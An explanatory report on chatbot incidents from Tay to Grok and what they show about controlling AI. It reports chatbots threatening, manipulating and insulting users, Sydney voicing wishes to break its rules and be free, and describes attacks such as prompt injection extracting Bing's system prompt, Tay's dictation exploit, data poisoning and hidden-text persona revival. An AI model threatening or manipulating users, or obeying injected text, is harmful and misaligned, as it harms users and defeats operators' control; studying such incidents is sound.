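# How chatbot incidents shaped beliefs about whether AI can be controlled

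## What happened, and what does it mean to control an AI?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. A chatbot incident is a publicly reported episode in which a deployed chatbot produces output that its developer did not want or would not defend. Chatbots constantly make small mistakes that hardly anyone notices, but a few incidents since 2016 have made front pages and been discussed in legislatures. Journalists, researchers and politicians have cited them as evidence about whether people can control artificial intelligence. How good that evidence is depends on what happened in each case and on what "control" means, and people who argue about these incidents often mean different things by it.

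The main episodes, in order:

- March 2016: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours.
- February 2023: Microsoft's new Bing search engine, whose chatbot had the internal codename Sydney, produced threats, insults and declarations of love.
- February 2024: Google's Gemini generated historically false pictures, among them racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War, and Google switched off its images of people.
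- November 2024: Gemini sent a student who was asking for homework help a message telling him to die.
- May 2025: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.
- July 2025: Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler.
- Winter 2025–26: users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images.

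The Sydney incident takes the longest to describe, and it is hard to understand without some idea of how developers shape a chatbot's behavior.

### How developers set a chatbot's behaviour

Nobody writes a modern chatbot's replies in advance. They come from a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) summarises an account of how such a system is built, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in the same week as the Sydney affair. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next word across billions of sentences, many of them from the internet. In OpenAI's example, the model has to complete a sentence about someone who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. From this practice the model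 picks up grammar, facts and many of the biases in the text. It also learns how quarrels, love letters and science-fiction monologues tend to go, because the internet contains many of each.

A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text in almost any manner. Developers narrow this range by fine-tuning. Human reviewers judge replies using written guidelines, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of replies they consider good more likely. Because fine-tuning only changes the probabilities, an unusual enough conversation can make other kinds of replies likely again.

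The operator also gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It may set the chatbot's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The model receives both these instructions and the user's messages as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the operator's words from anyone else's. A user can exploit this by writing a message that the model treats as a new instruction overriding the old ones, a trick called prompt injection.

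The conversation also shapes the model's behaviour. Before each reply, the software gives the model the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, and the conversation so far. The instructions make up much of that text in a short chat but only a small part after two hours, when most of it is what the user and the model have already written.

Operators also put ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that deletes forbidden replies or a counter that ends a chat after a set number of messages. Engineers can change these parts quickly, without retraining the model.

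### Sydney

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, when ChatGPT was ten weeks old, and opened it the same day to a limited group of testers, with a waiting list for others. Microsoft (2023) said the search engine ran on an unreleased OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, promised safeguards against harmful content, and said it wanted critical feedback from the preview. The model was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March.

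Microsoft had connected this model to its search index in a system called Prometheus. According to *Building the New Bing*, a post by the Microsoft executive Jordi Ribas, one component turned a user's question into a series of internal web searches and passed the results to the model so that its answers would be based on current information. As a side effect, once people began to write about the chatbot, their articles and tweets could appear in its search results and become part of the text it used to write its next reply.

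The instructions stayed secret for one day. The Wikipedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)* reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, announced on 8 February that he had extracted the system prompt by prompt injection, and that Marvin von Hagen also extracted it on 9 February. Most of the instructions addressed the chatbot as Sydney, and one was never to disclose that name. Microsoft confirmed to the technology site The Verge on 14 February that the leaked text was genuine.

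By then testers were posting stranger exchanges. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told some testers to change their attitude after they corrected its claim that the year was still 2022. When von Hagen asked what it thought of him, it found his tweet about the leak through a web search, described him as a potential threat and added that "my rules are more important than not harming you". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded it listing blackmail, hacking and exposure among the things it could do to him before the reply disappeared from his screen. It also accused an Associated Press reporter, whose agency had covered its faults, of committing a murder in the 1990s.

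The conversation that made Sydney famous took place on the evening of 14 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with it for two hours, and the paper published his column and the full transcript on 16 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote that he had lost sleep over the exchange and that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. The transcript shows that he asked which new ability it would like to have, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress. The chatbot replied that it doubted it had one, then suggested that such a self might want to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated these wishes to it and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. Its response opened with a disclaimer that this was an experiment and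 not "the real me", followed by a long list of wishes, including to be free, to be powerful, to break its rules and to be alive. The Times put the wish to be alive in the transcript's headline.

The second hour of the conversation is harder to attribute to Roose's prompting than the dark monologue, which a sceptic can say he asked for. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him, and it kept repeating that it loved him while he tried to change the subject. It also wrote that he did not love his wife and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then wrote again that it loved him.

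At one point the chatbot produced a passage about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. Microsoft's filter deleted it, but only after Roose had seen it.

Microsoft had already offered a partial explanation about a week after the launch, in a post on its early lessons called *The new Bing & Edge*. The company wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, added on Twitter that in long exchanges the system mislabelled who had said what, so the model continued the pattern of the conversation and kept arguing if that pattern was an argument.

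This explanation agrees with how language models work, and it fits Roose's two-hour conversation well. It fits von Hagen's case less well, since a question about himself and a search result about the leak set off that reply. The explanation was also incomplete. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the further a user teases a model away from reality, the further it drifts. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the release about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. If so, part of the cause was a decision to release a model that its makers thought was unfinished.

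Scott also called Roose's conversation the kind of thing that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a user had already reported similar behaviour to Microsoft three months earlier. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. By her account, it turned rude after she compared it to a robot, and when she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, noted that Fortune could not authenticate the exchange, though it closely resembles what American testers met in February. Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, points out that the complaint predates the public release of ChatGPT.

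Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020, but its forum representative did not understand what Gupta was talking about. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) reported that Parakhin wrote in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later conceded that his team had missed some cases. She could forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but was less willing to excuse their surprise, given Tay and the chatbots that other companies had withdrawn since.

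On 17 February, ten days after the launch and one day after Roose's column, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. A second Microsoft post titled *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Around the same time, the chatbot began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Some users were furious and complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and promised longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By June, the limit was 30 turns per session.

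### Four questions in one

Ask whether Microsoft could control Sydney and the answer depends on which of four things one means.

Output control is a developer's ability to predict and prevent what its system says or does. Microsoft did neither here, since its executives did not foresee the behaviour and neither the system prompt nor the filter stopped it. The company argued that the failures were rare. It reported that 71% of testers gave the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, and that only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more. These figures are relevant but less reassuring than they seem. Microsoft said trouble could begin at 15 questions, which is about 30 messages with the replies, so the share of chats at risk was larger than 1%, and Microsoft did not publish it. The company had also given more than a million people access within two weeks. If each of them had held a single conversation,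 1% would be more than ten thousand conversations. A fault can be rare for any one user and still be certain to occur somewhere, and one published transcript is enough to make it news.

Microsoft could argue that users had provoked its chatbot, but Google could not say the same of an incident in November 2024. A graduate student in Michigan was asking Gemini homework questions about the problems of ageing adults when it replied with a paragraph that addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and asked him to die. Google told CBS News that large language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. Google gave no technical cause, and it called the message nonsensical although its meaning was clear. Its statement did concede a failure of output control, since its policy against such messages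 had not stopped this one.

Correction is the ability to change, restrict or switch off a system after it has misbehaved. Microsoft did rather well at this. Sydney ran on computers Microsoft operated, so the company could change the service for every user at once, and it did so within three days of the conversation with Roose. The chatbot's statements about wanting to be free did not affect the engineers' ability to shorten its conversations.

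The limit removed the conditions in which the behaviour appeared but left the underlying model largely unchanged. In the spring of 2023 Cristiano Giardina built a website that used hidden text to bring the Sydney persona back. A year after the original affair, users were again getting threats from the same product, by then renamed Copilot, and Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. The correction also came a day after Roose's column but 86 days after Gupta's forum complaint, which nobody at Microsoft had understood. The version in India may have differed from the one Microsoft launched in February, so the longer figure is not a clean measure of delay, but Microsoft plainly needed better monitoring than a user forum.

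A different question is which people or companies decide how a system behaves and when the public gets it, and who can overrule them. This includes owner steering, in which the company or person who owns a chatbot deliberately adjusts its views or conduct. The question was difficult with Sydney because OpenAI had built the model but Microsoft deployed it. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, with processes that Microsoft says date to 2021. In a 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports of strange behaviour towards users, but did nothing to stop the wider release. A Microsoft spokesman denied this in the same article, saying that the Indian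 tests had used no OpenAI model and that the 2023 release had been properly reviewed.

Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (April 2026). OpenAI's directors seem not to have known about the unapproved test either, because the company's chief executive failed to tell them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey. A company can have perfect technical control of a chatbot and still lack adequate control over how it is used, because nobody else may be able to check the person giving the orders.

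Loss of control is a situation in which a capable AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The Sydney episode did not meet this definition, although Sydney's monologue about escaping the chatbox might have come from a film about machines that refuse to be switched off. Sydney could search the web and write text. Roose told his readers that it could talk about hacking computers and spreading propaganda but could not do either. It had no means of copying itself or resisting an update, and there is no sign that it tried. Roose also noted that he could have ended the conversation by closing the browser window.

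Text can also do harm, and Roose worried that such systems would learn to persuade people into destructive acts. That is a serious concern, but it could happen even if people could still switch the systems off. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, made a larger claim when he told Time magazine that Sydney was the type of system he expected to "become existentially dangerous". He was referring to Sydney's successors, and his claim rests on the inference that a developer who cannot predict what a weak system will write will also be unable to stop a strong one from acting. Sydney shows only that developers may fail to predict what a weak system will write. Microsoft's quick correction is slight evidence that they could stop a strong one, though how much it counts depends on whether later systems would be as easy to restrict as a chatbot in a search engine.

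## Why is Microsoft's Tay still cited as a warning?

Sydney was the second chatbot to embarrass Microsoft in public. The first was Tay, released on 23 March 2016, which answered people on Twitter in the slang and emojis of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said it wanted to entertain people and study how they talk to one another online. On launch day, Fortune (2016) described such bots as research projects that might never become products.

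Tay was a far simpler program than Sydney. Microsoft built it on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, most of them in China. As Neff and Nagy explain in *Talking to Bots* (2016), both programs searched a large stock of recorded conversations and ranked possible replies to the user's last message. The XiaoIce team claimed that its stock covered 51 percent of common human conversations. Tay could also tell jokes, comment on selfies and repeat sentences on request. Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it, which encouraged them to test what they could teach it.

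According to an IEEE Spectrum article reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a few hours after the launch someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Soon Tay was tweeting that Hitler was right and that the Holocaust was made up. It also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of a harassment campaign. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 93,000 tweets.

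Microsoft's explanations did not quite agree. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes an e-mailed statement in which the company called Tay a machine learning project and attributed its inappropriate replies to its learning. The German broadcaster DW quoted another statement that blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in the post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built filters and stress-tested the bot, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. He took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He did not say what the vulnerability was, and people have argued about it ever since.

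### Dictation or learning?

The most likely cause of Tay's offensive tweets is a feature that let any user dictate what it posted. When a user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed and then posted whatever the user typed next. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users in this way, although its headline suggests that Tay had learned to be racist.

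BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such things. The user then tried the "repeat after me" command, and Tay made the remark. Tay could evidently avoid some subjects when it generated its own replies, but the command bypassed that protection. Users found a similar gap in a picture game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and put a caption over it. They sent it photographs of Hitler.

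*Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes the most extreme version of this argument, that learning had nothing to do with the abuse. The blogger says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated by users. He published only a small sample, which he admits was not random, so nobody can check his count. He also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who concluded that the repeat command came from ALICE, an open-source library of chatbot rules, or something like it, and was left in because of poor testing. The post does explain well why the dictation was left out of later accounts, because it shows that users cropped their own instructions out of screenshots and kept only Tay's last line.

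Dictation does not explain all of Tay's offensive replies, though, and Tay seems to have generated some itself. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay on its first day for failing to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, it replied with a line about Swift and rape.

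New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains how a program can write tweets like Tay's without holding any opinion. It only needs to identify "Holocaust" as a noun and find words that tend to go with it. Some of Tay's notorious tweets were not dictated by users. Most probably were, but the proportions are unknown. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned". Only someone with access to Microsoft's logs could determine that.

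### Who should have seen it coming?

Many people who built bots thought it was obvious why Tay was a warning. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft should have known better because established practice already met a higher standard. She credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake, unlike a speaker at a recent symposium who had denied any responsibility for his own Twitter bots.

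Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, turned this reaction into a general argument. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Its developers cannot be confident how it will behave, they argue, because it goes on changing after release. Lee's team may not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have foreseen that Tay would do something unforeseen. The three had warned about such software in 2008, and in 2011 had written that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They ask four things of developers and regulators:

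- control over what the system learns from at the start
- laws to protect the public, with something like the review boards that vet university experiments on people
- candour about what the developers do not know
- more testing and filtering, and longer lead times, than for ordinary software

Microsoft shut Tay down quickly, but Miller and colleagues say nobody outside the company knows whether the tweets or the public outcry prompted the shutdown. They argue that staff should have been checking Tay's output for at least the first 24 hours. That would have been demanding, since Tay sent about a hundred tweets a minute. But if a person needs ten seconds to judge a tweet, 17 people working at once could have kept up, and Microsoft could have afforded to pay them.

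The diagnosis is the weaker part of their case. If the worst tweets came from a repeat command, the fault lay in a fixed feature that would have behaved the same way in any test. Microsoft then looks more careless, since a tester could have found the problem in a minute. But Tay becomes weaker evidence that learning software is inherently unpredictable, a premise on which the argument for special duties on such software depends.

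Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and found two broad reactions. Some users saw Tay as a passive victim and blamed people for what it had done. They wrote that it had held up a mirror to society, or that Twitter had brought it up badly. Others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was escaping human control. They mentioned Skynet and Ultron, the murderous machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

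Neff and Nagy find neither account satisfying and propose "symbiotic agency", meaning that users and program produced the behaviour together. Their best evidence is XiaoIce, which ran on similar code in China and caused no comparable scandal. This suggests that the users mattered, but the two bots also differed in language, platform and how publicly they talked, so the comparison cannot isolate the users' effect. The tweets are also weak evidence that Tay changed beliefs, because they record what people said after the event, and someone who joked about Skynet in March 2016 may have believed the same thing a month earlier.

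### Was the data poisoned?

A third lesson comes from computer security. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that has included an entry called "Tay Poisoning" since October 2020. Data poisoning means corrupting the material a system learns from so that it misbehaves later. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines it as modifying the underlying data or its labels.

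According to the MITRE entry, Tay trained on its conversations, and attackers exploited this by feeding it abuse through the "repeat after me" command. This skewed the training data, and Tay then repeated the abuse, unprompted, to innocent users.

The claim that Tay was poisoned is partly well supported, since anyone could talk to Tay and Microsoft had advertised that it learned from conversation. But users could also command Tay to repeat a sentence, which produces one bad tweet and requires no change to Tay's data. This counts as poisoning only if Tay also stored the sentence and later used it with someone who had not asked for it. The entry cites Microsoft's apology, the IEEE Spectrum article and two incident databases. The apology mentions a vulnerability without naming it, so it is as consistent with dictation as with poisoning.

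The unprovoked line about Taylor Swift comes closer to supporting the entry, but Tay produced it on its first day, and the public data Microsoft started from could have contained ugly phrases before trolls began talking to it. Fortune also reported that Tay recorded conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. If it learned that way, it would have repeated much of the abuse only to the people who had sent it.

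Poisoning may have contributed, but it probably doesn't explain the tweets that made Tay famous. A security team that blamed poisoning would guard its training data and might leave the command in place.

The entry also lists 4chan users as the attacker, Tay as the target and Microsoft as the source of the report. This makes Microsoft the victim, whereas Miller and colleagues held it responsible. According to teaching notes by Yee Wei Law, Microsoft and MITRE jointly released the catalogue's forerunner in 2020.

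ATLAS now contains a much clearer case than Tay, though it makes a duller story. Researchers hid instructions in emails and documents. ChatGPT read the instructions, saved them to its memory, and followed them in later conversations.

### Why people keep telling it

Tay became an anecdote almost at once. On 24 March 2016 a Twitter user wrote that it had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours, and joked that he was not at all concerned about the future of AI. The Verge reproduced the tweet, which summed up what happened. The same day Jesse Walker (2016), an editor at *Reason* magazine, offered mock lessons, including that any AI will inevitably turn into a Nazi, "so we're doomed". *The Tragic Tale of Tay the Chatbot*, from New York University, retells it in comic verse. The story is short and offensive, nobody died, and it takes no technical knowledge to follow.

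Tay is also unusually adaptable as a warning, partly because the cause of its behavior was never settled. Within a day of the launch, Loukides (2016) used it in *Learning from Tay* to argue that AI will reflect our prejudices, including hidden ones. By 25 March, WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) had presented it as a warning to companies about trolls. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) asked who is responsible when a machine "learns to be evil".

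Teachers soon began using Tay as an example. Santa Clara University's ethics post *A Tale of Two Chatbots* compared Tay with XiaoIce. A year after Tay's launch, *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), from a student course at Harvard, used it to discuss crowdsourced training data. eCampusOntario's open textbook *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* gives Tay as an example of data poisoning because malicious users manipulated its learning process. In 2023, coverage of Sydney, including Matsakis's report, brought up Tay again.

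The most widely repeated accounts of Tay leave out how the episode ended. Microsoft switched Tay off in less than a day, so its record on correction is fairly good, though not spotless. On 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before going offline again, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. Tay did nothing to cause this mistake by Microsoft's staff. Switching a bot off is also a limited form of correction, since it does not show that anyone could have repaired the bot.

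The short version of the story also makes Tay sound like an early ChatGPT. A modern language model composes nearly everything it writes, and its developers generally do not retrain it on conversations as they happen, so trolls cannot retrain it overnight in the way people believe they retrained Tay. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 resembled Tay's posts, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the two incidents had a similar cause.

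One lesson from Tay still applies even though the technology has changed. The public will try things that a developer's testers did not, and some people will look for those gaps for fun. Microsoft had known this for almost seven years when it launched Sydney.

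## Did the news describe rogue machines or defective products?

Most people encountered these chatbots only in the news, where reporters had to choose the subject of each sentence. "Sydney threatened a student" and "Microsoft released a chatbot that produces threats" can both accurately describe the same event, but the first suggests a rogue machine and the second a defective product. A news frame is the selection of facts and wording a reporter uses to tell readers what kind of problem an event is.

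The rogue-machine frame treats the chatbot as the actor and describes it with verbs normally used of people, such as "wants", "lies", "threatens" and "falls in love". The worry is that a machine has aims of its own, and readers ask what it will do once it is more capable. The defective-product frame focuses on what the company did, such as rushing, releasing, failing to test or withdrawing a product. Readers then ask who checked the product and who should pay for the harm. Product-liability bills fit this frame.

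The choice of description affects what an incident seems to show about control. Someone who sees Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as a rogue machine has a reason to fear loss of control, while someone who sees it as a defective product learns about output control and Microsoft's habits, and may expect better testing to solve the problem.

### How reporters described Sydney

Roose's column is the best-known example of the rogue-machine frame. In it, Sydney tells him its dark fantasies, declares its love "out of nowhere" and turns from "love-struck flirt to obsessive stalker". Roose compares it to a moody teenager trapped against its will inside a second-rate search engine. But he also tells readers that he understands how these models work, and that he had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that a chatbot was sentient. He suggests that the model might have been drawing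 on novels in which an AI seduces a human. He gives these caveats a few sentences and spends much of the column on the love story.

The headline over the transcript made a stronger claim than Roose's column. The chatbot had written only that a shadow self, if it had one, would want to be alive. Roose included that condition, but the headline omitted it, so the wish reads as something the chatbot volunteered about itself.

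The headline and text also differ in The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023). The article first lists the chatbot's misdeeds, including sulking and gaslighting, then warns readers that it is "extremely easy to get carried away with the fiction" of a chatbot going rogue. It points out that Microsoft's disclaimer had warned users of possible surprises, and that the training text includes moody teenagers' blog posts and science fiction about rogue AI. By the end, the article is discussing Microsoft's need to avoid building another Tay.

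TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* more consistently portrayed the chatbot as a rogue machine. It described the chatbot's "alter ego", apparently unstable personality and ability to "brush off" safety features. Its main expert, Connor Leahy, called such systems alien and Sydney "a warning shot". TIME also reported that technology companies were rushing products to market, but presented this as the reason more dangerous systems would follow. A reader could conclude that better testing would only postpone the problem.

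In *Worse than wrong, Microsoft's 'Sydney' is too convincing*, written for Bloomberg, Parmy Olson held Microsoft responsible. She argued that the company had been unwise to put a language model in a search engine at all, and that it should have known better after Tay. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told her that the technology was "simply not fit for purpose" where users need reliable facts. Olson compared the chatbot to other faulty products. Companies had promoted image-recognition programs that detected covid in X-rays with 99 percent accuracy in testing but did far worse in hospitals, and Tesla had just recalled more than 360,000 cars because of their self-driving software. She suggested that Microsoft consider something simpler, like the short summaries at the top of Google's results.

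Even Olson used both frames. She wrote that giving the chatbot more personality might have raised the chances of it "acting like a psychopath", and she considered emotional manipulation a more serious risk than wrong answers. The two views are consistent, because a product that produces manipulative text can be defective whether or not anything inside it intends to manipulate.

Both frames appear in the coverage of one false statement. The chatbot told a member of The Verge's staff that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams. This can be read as a machine's confession or as a search engine's factual error, and only the second reading has any evidence behind it. The Verge put the claim in its opening list of misbehaviour, then discussed it again as disinformation that could embarrass Microsoft. TIME noted that there was no evidence for the claim, but listed it between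 a threat to a student and a declaration of love. Olson listed it among the errors that a simpler search tool would avoid.

The people who catalogue incidents had the same difficulty. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, filed The Verge's article under an incident about Bing's problems with "factual accuracy". It filed TIME's article *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) under an incident in which the search tool "declared threats against users".

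Fortune changed its emphasis within days. On 14 February, the headline of Pringle's (2023) *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* also quoted the chatbot's statement that it "feels sad and scared". Four days later, Mollman wrote about OpenAI and Microsoft trying to reassure the public. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented the chatbot as both a defective product and a rogue machine within a few lines. It opened with Microsoft's failure to reinvent web search, then described a chatbot that "spoke like a classic Hollywood rogue AI".

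Journalists who knew how the program worked still reacted to it as they would to a person. Matt O'Brien was the Associated Press reporter whom the chatbot had accused of murder and compared to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, he knew that it could not think or feel, but this did not make him less unsettled. Some of the rogue-machine wording may simply be an honest report of what the conversations were like.

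### How reporters described Grok

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, several large news organisations led with the company, including AP News in *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) and Bloomberg Government in *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025) led with the posts but still directed suspicion at the company.

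Two headlines about Grok's posts did not fully treat the chatbot as a product. In the AP headline the company "scrubs" and the chatbot "makes", so xAI appears as the party cleaning up and Grok as the party that did wrong. The wording follows xAI's own statement that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". PinkNews' headline, *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), is harsher on the company, but it still has the firm deleting posts and Grok naming itself "MechaHitler". A report that fully treated Grok as a defective product would say that xAI had released or altered something that produced these posts.

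The rogue-machine frame persisted too. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* also described a "meltdown". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) attributed an apology to the chatbot, although the text, posted on Grok's account, was plainly a company statement. It referred to "our intent for @grok" and blamed an update to a "code path" that had been active for 16 hours. A program cannot take responsibility for an update that its developers made, so this wording shifted the apology from the people who owed it to the software they had changed.

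Other reporters looked for a decision behind the posts. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) pointed to xAI's instructions to Grok, updated over the 4 July weekend, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. CBS News connected the posts with Elon Musk's announcement, days earlier, that Grok had improved "significantly", and recalled the "unauthorized modification" that xAI had blamed for Grok's behaviour in May. These reports fit neither frame well, because neither "defective" nor "rogue" quite describes a chatbot that behaves as its owner asked, even if it goes further than he wanted.

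*Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) focuses on the chatbot but names its owner. Of these Grok headlines, only Czopek's leaves out Musk. The Sydney headlines name Microsoft, OpenAI or Bing, but none names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The most visible change in these headlines between 2023 and 2025 was the addition of a famous owner's name, which falls short of a shift in focus from the machine to the company.

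This comparison is doubtful evidence about journalism in general. The Sydney pieces were mostly columns and features, several by people who had talked to the chatbot themselves, while most of the Grok pieces were short news reports written as xAI was deleting posts. A columnist describing a two-hour conversation will make the chatbot the subject of many sentences, and a news agency reporter with a company statement will lead with the company. Grok also posted publicly on a network that Musk owned, and he had praised it there, so his name was bound to come up. Either the difference in genre or the difference in the facts being reported could explain the wording.

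### What researchers have counted

Larger samples avoid the problem of picking headlines. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A program labelled these sentences using FrameNet, a catalogue of everyday situations and the roles people and things play in them. The word "warn", for example, belongs to the situation Warning, which has a speaker and a topic. These linguistic frames are much narrower than news frames, but they let researchers count who does what to whom across thousands of articles.

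Coverage grew enormously. The abstract gives a tenfold rise, though the monthly averages in the text, 132 articles before and 842 after, make it a little over sixfold. Coverage also became more worried:

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger (first annotator) | 35% | 64% |
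| Same measure (second annotator) | 31% | 67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats (first annotator) | 13% | 28% |
| Same measure (second annotator) | 16% | 30.5% |

The share of frames labelled Warning tripled. For the last four rows, two people classified 400 danger-related sentences by hand, half from each period. Their figures differ slightly but show the same trend.

The rise in unspecified threats is the most interesting result, because a vague danger fits neither news frame. A sentence about "the risks of AI" doesn't describe a machine with aims or a company that failed to test its product. The other main source of the increase was danger from particular uses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, where the user is usually at fault. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that can do most things people can, stayed at about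 1.9% of the total. The increase in alarming coverage therefore didn't necessarily mean that readers saw more stories about rogue machines.

Ryazanov and colleagues also looked for human-like wording, meaning sentences in which AI thinks, believes or speaks. The share of such sentences fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, partly because more than a fifth of the earlier examples came from a single cliché about image generators showing what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. Expressions such as "AI said" became more common. Coverage grew so much that the number of sentences with human-like wording still rose from 190 to 1,011, so a general news reader was far more likely to come across one.

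This decline is weak evidence about Sydney. The sample excluded sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times. The team also counted only sentences that gave the human role to the word "AI" itself, so "Sydney told me it loved me" would not have qualified in any newspaper. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT, they found that the chatbot often appeared as a conversation partner, answering people or receiving their requests, whereas "AI" had a wider range of roles.

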